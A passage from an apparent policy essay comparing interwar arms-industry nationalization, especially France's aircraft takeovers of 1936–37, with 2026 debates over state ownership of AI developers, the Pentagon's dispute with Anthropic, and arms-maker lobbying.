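France, by contrast, made aircraft the centre of its programme. The Popular Front, an alliance of Socialists, Communists and the more moderate Radicals, won the election of May 1936 after promising to nationalize the war industries. According to Chapman (1990), in *State Capitalism and Working-Class Radicalism in the French Aircraft Industry*, support extended well beyond the left to veterans' associations, and even centre-right politicians could accept nationalization if it was limited to arms. Anger about wartime profits had lasted. Grant cites a parliamentary calculation that the engine maker Gnôme et Rhône earned 33.6 million francs in 1916 but reported 14.3 million.

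The defence minister, Édouard Daladier, presented the bill as a step towards peace. The Evening Star's *Manufacture of Arms* (1936) reported that he told the Senate that those who wanted peace should show it "by following our example". The air minister, Pierre Cot, had the more practical aim of getting 2,400 modern warplanes by June 1940. The aircraft industry consisted of many small, inefficient firms that earlier ministers had failed to persuade to merge, and he saw nationalization as the quickest way to get the planes.

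The Chamber of Deputies passed the bill by 484 votes to 85. According to TIME's *FRANCE* (1936), a three-member committee would set the price of each factory, looking mainly at dividends and at the share price over the previous seven years. The government and the owners would each choose one member, and the two sides would agree on the third or leave the choice to a court. Companies that made arms only as a sideline would stay private until a war, under strict inspection.

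In June the New Zealand Herald's *French Armaments* (1936) reported that the French government expected to nationalize twelve works completely, including those of Schneider, Hotchkiss, Brandt and Renault. In practice each ministry chose what to nationalize, and Renault lost its tank workshop but kept its car business.

| Ministry | What the state took | What stayed private |
|---|---|---|
| War | Nine munitions firms, which became state arsenals | Firms that made arms only as a sideline |
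| Navy | Two minor firms | The main private shipyards |
| Air | About 80 percent of airframe production and one engine maker | The largest engine makers and several design offices |

Cot's limited budget explains much of the pattern. Parliament gave him 270 million of the 400 million francs he wanted and told him to finish by the end of March 1937. Gnôme et Rhône's shares alone were worth 231 million, so he bought only small stakes in it and in another engine maker, Hispano-Suiza. These gave the government board seats but no control. For the airframe factories, he created regional companies in which the state held two-thirds of the shares and private investors could hold the rest. He hoped this would keep them more flexible than government departments.

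Cot also needed the industry's designers. One official remarked that buying buildings and machines was a question of money, but "to nationalize brains posed a more delicate problem". Cot therefore put Henry Potez and Marcel Bloch, two of the leading manufacturers, in charge of two of the new companies. The state took over Bloch's company on 16 January 1937, according to Dassault Aviation, its successor. Chapman gives estimates of 27 million francs for Bloch's property and 65 million for Potez's. Each man also received a salary of 300,000 francs a year. They kept their research offices, leased them to the state companies, and earned a percentage on every aircraft built to their designs. Cot later capped part of these payments at a million francs a year. Other designers stayed independent and could earn about 15 percent of the value of each aircraft the state built from their prototypes.

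France nationalized the factories but did not remove the private reward for larger orders. A designer who received a percentage on every bomber still gained when the air force bought more, even though the state now owned the factory.

### What happened to output and exports

Aircraft deliveries to the French air force fell from 569 in 1936 to 418 in 1937. By the end of that year Germany was building aircraft six times as fast as France. Conservatives blamed nationalization, higher wages and the forty-hour week that the same government had introduced. These accusations continued in 1942, when the collaborationist Vichy government tried Daladier and other former leaders at Riom for leaving France unprepared.

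Historians still disagree about how much the Popular Front was to blame. Frankenstein argues in *State interference and rearmament in France 1935-1939* that private initiative had plainly failed and that the state had to become both manufacturer and banker. Alfred Sauvy, an economist and historian of the interwar economy, heavily blamed the forty-hour week for holding back French industry in general. Chapman takes a position between them, accepting that the takeovers disrupted work in 1937, as officials listed property and moved staff. But he thinks the worst obstacles were old machinery, late deliveries of parts and, above all, a lack of money. The French air force received only a sixth of France's defence budget that year, while the British air force received a third of Britain's.

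The details mostly support Chapman. More than half of the aircraft delivered in 1937 were bombers, which take longer to build than fighters, so the fall in numbers overstates the fall in work done. An Air Ministry engineer found that output per hour had dropped 5 percent in the one factory where he could make a fair comparison, and he did not think the problem was serious. Cot said a private firm had taken 40 percent longer than a state company to build the same bomber and had charged 20 percent more, though he was defending his own policy.

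The strongest evidence that ownership did not hold production down is that output rose once the money arrived. In March 1938, days after Germany annexed Austria, the French government adopted a plan for about 4,700 aircraft. It had spent 116 million francs on aircraft plant and equipment in 1937, but by June 1940 the total had reached 4 billion. A single president now ran all the state companies and made each factory specialise. For the Morane 406 fighter, Toulouse built the tails, a Paris suburb the wings and La Rochelle the fuselages, and workers near Nantes assembled them. By the spring of 1940 the industry was delivering several hundred warplanes a month, although ownership had not changed since 1937.

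The effect of the forty-hour week is harder to judge, because the government abandoned it in late 1938, just as mass production began. Chapman thinks it had mattered little before then except in design offices. France's recovery does not prove that nationalization was necessary, because Britain left its aircraft firms private, paid for extra factories that car makers ran, and built nearly 8,000 aircraft in 1939. French production also rose too late, and a photograph taken in Toulouse three days after the armistice of June 1940 shows some of the country's best fighters still coming off the production line.

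The American minority's prediction about full order books came partly true in France. In 1937 Cot's ministry put extra workers on bombers to avoid layoffs. In early 1939 the head of the air force, General Vuillemin, said that he could not train crews for more aircraft than the government had already planned, and that the surplus would only become obsolete. The air minister still wanted more orders, to avoid layoffs and keep the factories ready. State and private builders also pressed for more orders, with help from friends in parliament. In March the government raised the target to 8,094 aircraft and put the additional ones in reserve. Military need had not prompted the decision, though it looks wise in retrospect because war broke out six months later.

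Nationalization changed who promoted and approved French arms exports but did not end them. Every export from a state factory needed the cabinet's approval, and Daladier promised that there would be "no recourse and no appeal". But Cot also set up a public office to promote aircraft sales abroad, which the manufacturers' association had done before, and state-built Potez bombers went to Romania and Greece. The government had its own reasons to sell, since it wanted allies in eastern Europe.

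France also became a large customer of private arms makers overseas. It ordered 100 American fighters in 1938 and another 555 warplanes after the Munich crisis that autumn. As part of the second deal, it agreed to put $2.25 million into expanding the Glenn L. Martin Company, a private American aircraft maker. That was more than the US government was investing each year in the American aircraft industry.

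### The objection of states without arms industries

Countries that could not make their own weapons had good reason to fear nationalization elsewhere. A private manufacturer wanted their orders and would press its own government to allow the sale. If every supplier were a state factory, the buyer would have to persuade a foreign government, which might want a political favour in return or be friendly with the buyer's enemy. The League Covenant acknowledged this concern in 1919 by requiring the League's Council to consider these countries' needs.

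The danger was greatest in wartime, because a neutral government could let private firms supply a country at war but could not lawfully supply it itself. If Peru attacked Colombia when every arms factory in Europe and North America belonged to a government, Colombia could not lawfully buy arms from a neutral country. It would have to stockpile weapons in advance or make its own, and its neighbours would see it doing so. The League's commission had warned of this in 1921. Poland and Turkey built large state arms factories between the wars, even though private sellers were available.

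Countries that bought from private firms were never as independent as this argument implies. The British campaigner Fenner Brockway, as Grant summarises him, described how salesmen persuaded small countries to pay for arms with foreign bank loans. The banks asked their own governments to guarantee the loans, which gave those governments influence over the buyer. Supporters of nationalization could also propose a treaty obliging state factories to supply the victim of an attack, but its members would have had to agree on who the victim was. The United States had avoided making that judgment in its Neutrality Acts.

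### Whether state ownership slowed arming

The Soviet Union is the clearest test of nationalization because it had no private arms makers, so no shareholder gained from a war scare and no company could bribe a minister for an order. The country still built around 3,000 tanks and light tracked vehicles in 1932, before Hitler came to power, and by the mid-1930s it had the largest tank force in the world. It also supplied wars abroad, selling aircraft and tanks to the Spanish government for gold from 1936 and arming China against Japan from 1937.

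The Soviet record shows that a country can arm very quickly without anyone making a private profit from it. A government that owns its arms factories can also direct steel, labour and money to them without negotiating a price. But the Soviet record cannot show what state ownership would have done in a democracy, because Soviet leaders feared invasion and ruled without an elected parliament.

In Germany, state ownership helped speed up rearmament. Hugo Junkers, a leading aircraft designer, was reluctant to turn his company over to military production. The Nazi government forced him to give up control in 1933 and later took over the company, which became one of the main builders of German bombers. But Krupp, which stayed private, armed Germany as willingly as the nationalized Junkers company did.

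Warships provide a closer comparison. In the late 1930s, Japan built the two largest battleships in history to the same design, the *Yamato* at a state yard in Kure and the *Musashi* at Mitsubishi's private yard in Nagasaki. Who owned the yards made no difference to the government's decision to have both ships. Britain's *Dreadnought*, which set off a new round of the naval race in 1906, was built at the royal dockyard in Portsmouth.

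None of these cases shows that private firms were harmless. State ownership would have stopped the Vickers agent in Peru from offering Chile a larger order for the sake of his own commission, and no private American shipbuilder would have had a fortune at stake in disarmament or sent an agent to the 1927 Geneva naval conference. But it would not have changed the armed services' own ambitions, and the Nye Committee found signs that the Navy used the shipbuilders as a lobby. The American and British delegations at Geneva would still have disagreed about how many cruisers each navy needed and how large their guns should be.

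## State ownership and control of AI developers

Interwar governments that wanted more weapons got them from both state and private factories. This precedent counts against the idea that changing who owns AI developers would calm an AI race. No Western government has taken over a frontier developer, but in 2026 the idea came up in a Senate bill, in the president's remarks to reporters and in a bitter dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. People in these debates use "nationalization" for at least five different arrangements.

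| Arrangement | What the state gets | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Full nationalization | The whole company | The French aircraft factories of 1936–37 |
| Single national project | Direction of the country's best researchers and most of its chips | The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb |
| Shareholding | Part of the company's value, with or without votes | France's small stakes in two aircraft engine makers |
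| Compulsory orders | Particular goods, ahead of other customers | The US National Defense Act of 1916, which allowed obligatory orders in wartime |
| Public developer | Its own models, alongside private ones | The US Navy's shipyards |

### Taking over whole companies

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that the government should take over the two companies if investors give up on them. They think the companies may never make lasting profits, because their models cost a great deal to train and lose most of their value within months, while competitors give similar ones away. Under their plan, the government would split the companies. Research would go to something like a national laboratory, which Congress would oversee. The data centres would become a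 regulated utility with local or regional owners and paying customers. Staff would earn civil-service salaries.

Competing companies now train ever larger models to impress investors. Under the plan, a public owner could instead limit training according to its cost and benefit to the public. But the government would take over only after a collapse, when investors had already stopped funding the race. Investors were still enthusiastic in November 2026, when Anthropic ended its first day on the stock market worth about $1.75 trillion. The US Constitution requires fair compensation for property the government takes, so buying the company that day would have cost about a quarter of annual federal spending. The president could not simply seize it either, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman had no power to take over steel mills during the Korean War without authority from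 Congress.

A government can acquire an AI company more easily than it can keep the company's researchers. Pierre Cot, the French air minister, kept his aircraft designers by paying them a percentage on each plane. Schneier and Sanders would instead offer civil-service pay and say that employees who dislike it can go elsewhere. Senior American civil servants earn roughly $200,000 a year and leading AI researchers earn many times that, so a lot of the researchers would leave and take what they know to a private competitor or another country.

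The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, objects more broadly that every revolution in communications has brought calls for central control in the name of safety, jobs or sharing wealth. That history is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it does not show that they are always wrong. For example, few people want private companies to own nuclear weapons.

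Some executives treat nationalization as a real possibility. Around the start of March 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current path. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most mental work.) Wilkins's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports that Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, warned that developers who took away white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military would end up nationalized. Palantir sells to the military, so Karp had a commercial reason to give this warning. Neither man was proposing a takeover. Altman had just made a deal with the Pentagon, and Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that he sensed the threat of nationalization behind many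 of the public's questions to him.

### One national project

A government could also merge the leading developers, or at least their best researchers and most of their chips, into a single programme that it directs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the US government would do this by 2027 or 2028, partly because private companies could not protect model weights from Chinese spies. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The US Energy Department has also called for a "new Manhattan Project", according to *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, a Common Dreams opinion article opposing the idea.

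A merger would end the race among American companies, the part of the race that the United States can stop on its own. A single project could spend months testing a model without losing its place to an American rival. But if it combined three developers with a million chips each, a training run that took each company three months might take the project about one month. Its directors could use the time saved for testing or for a larger model. If Congress had founded the project to beat China, the directors would find testing harder to justify.

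Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, published an analysis in December 2024 of combining Western AI development into a single project. They could not say whether this would reduce racing overall, since companies would stop competing but China might try harder. They tentatively opposed it, mainly because it would concentrate power. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that a rival state might sabotage such a project if it feared losing permanently.

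The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for state control, because it kept up full speed after the rival it was meant to beat had dropped out. Many of its scientists joined to get the bomb before Germany did, but Germany had given up any serious attempt early in the project. American intelligence established this in late 1944, and the work went on, in large part because the United States was still at war with Japan. According to Common Dreams, Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to resign on ethical grounds. Profit did not keep the project going. Du Pont, whose executives had faced the Nye Committee a decade earlier, built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

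### Shares for the government

The American government already owns part of the chip maker Intel. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 percent, receiving 433 million new shares at $20.47 each in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants it had promised the company but not yet paid. It has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Two weeks before the deal, President Trump had demanded the chief executive's resignation over his business ties to China. Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*, describe the stake as part of Trump's wider embrace of government investment in private companies.

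In June 2026 Trump told reporters that making the public a partner in the leading AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). OpenAI had already proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to get voting power in AI companies as well as money. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes his bill, which would impose a one-time tax of half the stock of every AI company with annual sales above $200 million. A company with other lines of business would have to separate them from its AI work. A national fund would hold the shares permanently, under a seven-member board appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Sanders said the voting power would let the public stop harmful developments. Altman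 told Sanders he supported public equity but not a 50 percent share.

The bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, and its funding is doubtful. Sanders expects the fund to pay about $1,000 a person each year at first, or $340 billion for 340 million people. The bill would let the fund pay out 5 percent of its value annually, so it would have to hold $6.8 trillion of shares in companies worth twice that. Half of Anthropic at its first-day value would support annual payments of about $130 a person. But the money is supposed to come from company dividends, and Sanders concedes that many AI firms make no profit.

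A state fund with half the votes in every large developer could make all of them pause for safety at the same time, without any new law. It could also order them all to speed up, or to drop a product that embarrassed the president who had appointed its board. The fund's income would also depend on the companies' success. The government's stake in Intel carries almost no influence over the company, so it avoids the danger of political control but does nothing to restrain Intel.

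### Compulsory orders

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept government contracts needed for national defence and to fill them before its other orders. A maker of body armour, for example, would have to supply the army before a foreign police force. The Act excludes contracts of employment, so the government can use it to obtain a company's product but not to make a researcher stay and improve that product. President Biden used the Act in 2023 to make AI developers report their largest training runs, and Trump cancelled that requirement in January 2025.

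It is less clear whether the government can use the Act to demand a product on terms that the seller has refused to offer anyone. The question became urgent in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. Fortune, as quoted by Slashdot, called the threat a kind of "soft nationalization". The government would have taken over the one decision it cared about and left the company with its owners.

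### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company allowed them to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how those limits caused a rupture between the company and the government.

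Anthropic's limits on using Claude for autonomous weapons and surveillance existed only in the contract. The company could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and could not change or switch off a model after delivering it. In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that the law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

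On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military and its contractors, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The threats were hard to reconcile, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

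Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies that depended on them up to six months. An hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had just called Anthropic a hostile party in a memorandum, emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" to a contract.

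The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on sabotage of military systems by an adversary | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Before judgment | Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures | The judges refused to suspend the designation, citing an active military conflict |
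| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September 2026, for the government by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government had punished the company for its criticism and had no evidence that it would sabotage its model | Weighing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility |

The appeals ruling keeps Claude out of military systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit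 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

Both decisions can stand because the laws differ, but the judges disagreed about whether distrust of a supplier is enough to exclude it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called the technology a "fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But the government had conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other model of that kind, so Rao's point applies to every supplier and does not explain why the department excluded only one.

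The government's better argument concerns control in battle. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses. Thayer's institute, which is close to the Trump administration, supported the government in the Washington case. Michael also said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception. An officer under attack cannot wait for that call, so the department has a good reason to buy from another supplier, and Lin agreed that it was free to do so. But the risk of delay in battle does not justify forbidding a shipbuilder to use Claude for its payroll.

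### A state that removes a firm's restraint

The interwar critics of arms makers expected firms to push for more arms and hoped that the state would show restraint. In this dispute, the firm wanted a limit and the state used its power as a customer to remove it. Full state ownership would have made that easier, because a minister can order a state laboratory to drop a restriction, and a director who objects can resign but can hardly sue. The public learned what Michael and Amodei had written to each other because a private company sued the government.

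This was a single dispute with one administration. Anthropic wanted to restrict how the military used Claude, not to slow the race to build new models, and it was willing to sell for nearly every other military purpose. Its refusal did not deprive the Pentagon of AI for long. OpenAI announced a deal within hours, and people still disagree about whether that contract protects the same two limits in different words or gives them up. When several companies compete for a government's business, a company that refuses on principle mostly just loses the contract.

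Relying on such scruples is also open to a democratic objection, because voters did not choose Amodei. A different executive might use the same freedom to demand something worse. A law against mass surveillance with AI would bind every supplier and every agency, including a state developer. But Congress had not passed one, so the contract was one of the few limits specific to AI.

Hugo Junkers, an aircraft designer who resisted military production, lost his company to the Nazi government in 1933. Anthropic remained in private hands and won in one of the two courts that heard its dispute with the government. Courts that can overrule the government explain much of this difference, and they protect a private owner far better than they would protect the head of a government agency.

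### What state ties in China add

China shows how much control a state can have without owning a developer outright. The 2023 essay *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, published on Schneier on Security, described China's technology giants as nominally private but widely regarded as extensions of the state. That is too simple for newer companies such as DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund. But all of these companies need official approval before they offer a chatbot to the public, and the state has taken tiny "golden shares" in some large firms. In 2021 a state investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of its three board seats.

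Beijing has used this control both to speed companies up and to slow them down. It has paid for chip factories and research, but it also stopped the financial company Ant from selling shares in 2020, two days before trading was due to begin, and in 2026 it held back American chips that its own developers wanted. State power over a developer lets the government decide whether the developer speeds up or slows down, and Chinese leaders decide according to their own aims, which include catching up with the United States.

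These ties also supply an argument for escalation, because an American official can say that if Chinese companies already serve their state, American companies must serve theirs. If the US government took over its AI developers, Chinese officials could make the same argument with better evidence. If both governments wanted an agreement, they might find it easier to bargain over a single project each than over dozens of private companies, since each could speak for its whole industry.

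### Whether the 1936 arguments fit AI

Full nationalization would remove shareholders' reason to want a race but leave some reasons to sell. The utility that Schneier and Sanders propose would pay for its buildings partly from customer charges, so its managers would want more customers. A government with models to offer would also use them to win allies, much as France used weapons from its state factories to supply Romania and Greece. Partial ownership is worse than either full private or full state ownership, because the government gains the shareholder's motive and the company keeps it. The American government now decides on export licences while owning a tenth of Intel, which made more than a quarter of its 2024 sales in China.

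The managers of a state laboratory would have budgets to defend. To avoid regulation, a private developer tells Congress that China is close behind, and these managers could say the same to get more money. Lawmakers might even find them harder to doubt, since they could cite secret intelligence and would have no share price to protect.

Taken literally, the Nye majority's exemption for fast-changing technology would cover the design of AI models but not the data centres. Like the armour-plate works that the senators wanted to buy, data centres are expensive and fairly standard. France divided its aircraft industry in roughly this way, with state factories and private design offices. If the American government owned the data centres and rented them to competing developers, it could ration the computing power for large training runs, which would give it more control over the AI race than a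 share in the profits would.

The senators' case for the exemption, however, rested on wanting better aircraft as soon as possible, so they saw slow progress in a state factory as a drawback. That reasoning does not apply for anyone who wants AI development to slow down, since slow progress might then be a benefit. The benefit disappears if China does not slow down too, and a government that saw its own laboratory falling behind would probably respond with heavy spending, as France did in 1938.

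### A public developer as a yardstick for safety

Governments could also build their own models without taking over private companies. Schneier and Sanders proposed this in the 2023 essay, three years before their plan for a takeover. They wanted Congress to fund and direct a programme that would release models for anyone to build on. The government would not need to own chip factories or data centres. They admitted that a public developer might be slower and produce worse models, because it would face more political constraints and less competition, but they thought wider access justified these drawbacks. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories.

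The cost has risen sharply since 2023, when the essay put a single training run at more than $100 million. Anthropic has committed $70 billion for a year of computing power and infrastructure, though much of that is for serving customers. Congress spends about $200 billion a year on all research and development, according to Schneier and Sanders. Matching Anthropic's commitment would take about a third of that.

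A cheaper public developer might still be useful as a yardstick, as the navy yards were for the cost of cruisers. It could show what answering a million questions ought to cost and check companies' claims about safety. Suppose a company tells Congress that a proposed test would delay each model by six months. If a public laboratory has run the test on its own model in three weeks, Congress can ask the company to explain the difference. The laboratory could also confirm a company's warning. When Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, officials who had trained a similar model could have judged whether he was right.

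Justice Department lawyers told Lin in July 2026 that the Defense Department cannot evaluate AI models because they are so "staggeringly enormous and opaque," according to Fortune (2026). The lawyers had an interest in saying so, and according to evidence before Lin, the Defense Department and its cloud suppliers test every Claude model before approving it. But testing a finished model from outside reveals less than knowing how its developer built it.

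Comparing a public model with a private one works only if the two are alike, and that condition is harder to meet for safety than for cost. Switzerland's largest public model, Apertus, has 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a sixteenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. A small model may never show the behaviour that makes a large one dangerous, so its good safety record would be little evidence that the large one is safe.

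The government could give the public laboratory access to private models. Britain's AI Security Institute already has such access to some models. The laboratory could then test the dangerous models directly and use its own, smaller models to learn how training works. Its officials would need independence from the ministries that buy AI, or they would face pressure to declare a model safe because the army wanted it.

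### Concentration of power

The arguments over nationalization in 1936 were about prices, wartime capacity and peace. Hardly anyone in the Nye Committee's debate asked whether a government with its own armour-plate works would become too powerful at home. They had little reason to ask, because a state that owns a shipyard still needs sailors, officers and payroll clerks, any of whom can refuse an unlawful order or tell a newspaper about it.

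AI could do much of that work. A government that wants to read every citizen's messages now needs thousands of analysts, some of whom will object, but with a good enough model it would need only a few engineers. Autonomous weapons could reduce its dependence on soldiers in the same way. Anthropic's two limits covered these uses, and the Pentagon insisted on removing them. The Pentagon said that it wanted only lawful uses, and nothing in Lin's order shows that it planned an unlawful one. But it wrote the demand into all its AI contracts, and most surveillance law was written before such models existed.

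A single national project carries the greatest risk, because the same few officials would control the best models and decide who could use them, and secrecy would hide much of what they did. Outside laboratories would no longer have comparable models to check the government's claims. The Sanders bill would spread ownership among all citizens, but it would also give seven presidential appointees half the votes in every large developer. A public developer alongside private ones adds the least risk, since others could still compete with it and criticise it.

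Private ownership does not by itself disperse power over AI. A handful of executives control the frontier developers, and if one company pulled far ahead, its chief executive might gain the same ability to do without other people's cooperation. Merging a developer with a government that has an army and police would be more dangerous than leaving them separate, but elections give citizens some control over a government and none over a company. Whoever owns the developers, Congress could pass laws limiting surveillance and autonomous weapons, with courts and inspectors to enforce them. This would be easier before creating a state developer than after, when the agency and the president who controlled it would both argue against the limits.

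## Lobbying by the regulated firms, and rules against it

Most of the interwar remedies needed approval from legislatures and treaty conferences, where arms firms tried to weaken several of them. AI companies lobby more openly and with far more money than the arms firms did, and some ask for stricter rules.

### Du Pont and the draft treaty of 1925

The Nye Committee found that American arms makers knew the names of the American military delegates to the 1925 Geneva conference several weeks before the public did. One delegate told them he thought a licensing system was undesirable. At a meeting in the Commerce Department, officials went through the manufacturers' objections and prepared reservations to the draft treaty. Du Pont's representatives objected to disclosure.

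At Geneva the American delegation weakened the draft in two important ways, according to State Department papers that the committee saw but did not publish. The Du Pont representatives who had attended the Commerce Department meeting later expected exporters to face "some few inconveniences" but no serious obstacle.

The firms clearly had access, and they liked the result. But they may not have changed any delegate's mind, since at least one already agreed with them. The treaty failed because each producing state waited for the others to ratify it, not because of the firms. A stricter text would have given those states more reason to wait.

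### William Shearer and the naval conference of 1927

William Shearer appeared in Washington in 1924 as a naval expert and the inventor of a one-man torpedo. He sued to stop the Navy from sinking the battleship *Washington*, although the naval treaty of 1922 required the sinking. According to Time's *Lobbyist Shearer*, he later admitted that the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst had paid for the case.

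In 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to negotiate limits on cruisers and smaller warships. Three shipbuilders with large cruiser orders at stake, Bethlehem, Newport News and American Brown Boveri, paid Shearer to attend. He spent six weeks there, circulating statistics meant to keep the Americans and British from agreeing. According to the Senate Special Committee Investigating the Munitions Industry, he later testified that Admiral Pratt had urged him to go, and he had secret Navy information with him. He called his campaign "fast and vicious" and reported that the shipbuilders were delighted when the conference failed.

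The companies kept paying Shearer into 1929, while he promoted a war scare with Britain. When the House debated a bill for 15 cruisers, he handed out pamphlets that reused his Geneva material. Few congressmen knew where the material came from. One congressman, J. V. McClintic, complained in a message reproduced with Hoover's *Telegram Denying Association of Admiral Hilary Jones With William B. Shearer* that Shearer never disclosed who was paying him.

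The secret came out in 1929, when Shearer sued the three companies for back pay. Time's *Arson* reported that he sought $257,655 and said the companies had already paid him $25,000. The president of New York Shipbuilding told senators that the figure was about $46,750, according to the Australian Press Association. President Hoover publicly asked the companies for an explanation. In a letter published by The American Presidency Project, Bethlehem Steel's leaders replied that they could not remember hearing of Shearer before December 1927, several months after the conference.

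Shearer's own account of his influence is unreliable. In the lawsuit, where he was asking for money and had reason to exaggerate, he said he had spent heavily to "break up" the conference. Senators questioned him that September, when he had reason to be modest. According to the Australian Press Association's *Naval Propagandist*, he told them that he did not claim to have broken up the conference and that no American delegate had wanted it to fail.

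### The defeated embargo proposals

In 1928 Representative Theodore Burton, who had led the American delegation in 1925, proposed a ban on arms exports to countries at war. The manufacturers consulted the trade association for sporting guns and decided they did not need to lead the opposition themselves. Burton's proposal failed. In 1932 Representative Hamilton Fish proposed an agreement among countries to stop selling arms abroad, and Du Pont's representatives helped enlist the War and Navy Departments against it.

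Hoover's embargo proposal came closest to success. The Senate adopted it without opposition in January 1933. Senator Bingham of Connecticut, where Colt made guns and Pratt & Whitney made aircraft engines, then got the Senate to reconsider, and the measure died. The munitions companies and the Army Ordnance Association, whose members came from those companies, thanked him. A Du Pont representative had written that he saw no "occasion for alarm" about Hoover and the "cooky pushers" in the State Department.

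### Why the armed services sided with the firms

The War Department also opposed Hoover's embargo. The department relied on foreign orders to keep arms firms in business for the next war, and an embargo would have stopped those orders just when they were largest.

The Navy had similar reasons to protect its suppliers. Commander E. L. Cochrane said the Navy had handed Electric Boat fifteen years of its submarine developments "on a silver platter" because it wanted at least one commercial company to stay in that business.

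Politics strengthened the ties between officers and suppliers. Suppliers could campaign in public for the larger budgets that officers wanted, which officers could not easily do themselves. The Navy League, a pressure group for a larger fleet, took contributions from subsidised steamship companies and joined Navy officials in trying to defeat unfriendly congressmen. The Army Ordnance Association was active in War Department promotions, so ordnance officers had a personal reason not to offend it.

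The American military now has some comparable ties to AI companies. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives, including one each from OpenAI, Meta and Palantir, as reserve lieutenant colonels to advise it.

### Lobbying or state interests

The 1927 conference would probably have failed even without Shearer. Britain wanted about 70 cruisers, many of them small, to protect long trade routes. The United States had few overseas bases and wanted fewer but larger ships with heavier guns. In 1930 the same governments did agree on cruisers, at a conference in London, although American shipyards still wanted orders. This time, Hoover and the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, had worked out much of the bargain beforehand. The comparison isn't perfect, because the scandal of 1929 may have discouraged the shipbuilders from lobbying.

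The evidence that lobbying mattered is stronger for the 1933 embargo, because one senator from an arms-making state got the Senate to reverse a vote that nobody had opposed. But the new Roosevelt administration tried again that spring, and the House passed its version. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, whose members feared being drawn into a foreign conflict, then insisted that any embargo apply to both sides in a war, and the administration gave up. Lobbying may therefore have delayed the embargo's supporters by a few months, but isolationism kept them from getting the embargo they wanted.

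Manufacturers lobbied most successfully when a government department shared their aims and no president strongly opposed them. In such cases, the firms' influence is hard to separate from the state's own interest. David Shorten's *International Bankers, Postwar Settlement, and the Progressive Party of 1924* describes an industry that profited from both war and government largesse. The Nye Committee's evidence fits that description better than one of firms overruling officials.

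### The disclosure laws of 1936 and 1938

Congress chose to require disclosure of lobbying rather than ban it. The Merchant Marine Act of 1936, which subsidised American merchant ships, covered shipbuilders and shipping lines that held or wanted contracts under it. These companies had to file a statement before their lobbyists could approach Congress or the new Maritime Commission about shipping law. The statement gave the subject of the lobbying and the lobbyist's terms of employment and pay. The lobbyist then had to report pay and expenses within ten days of the end of each month.

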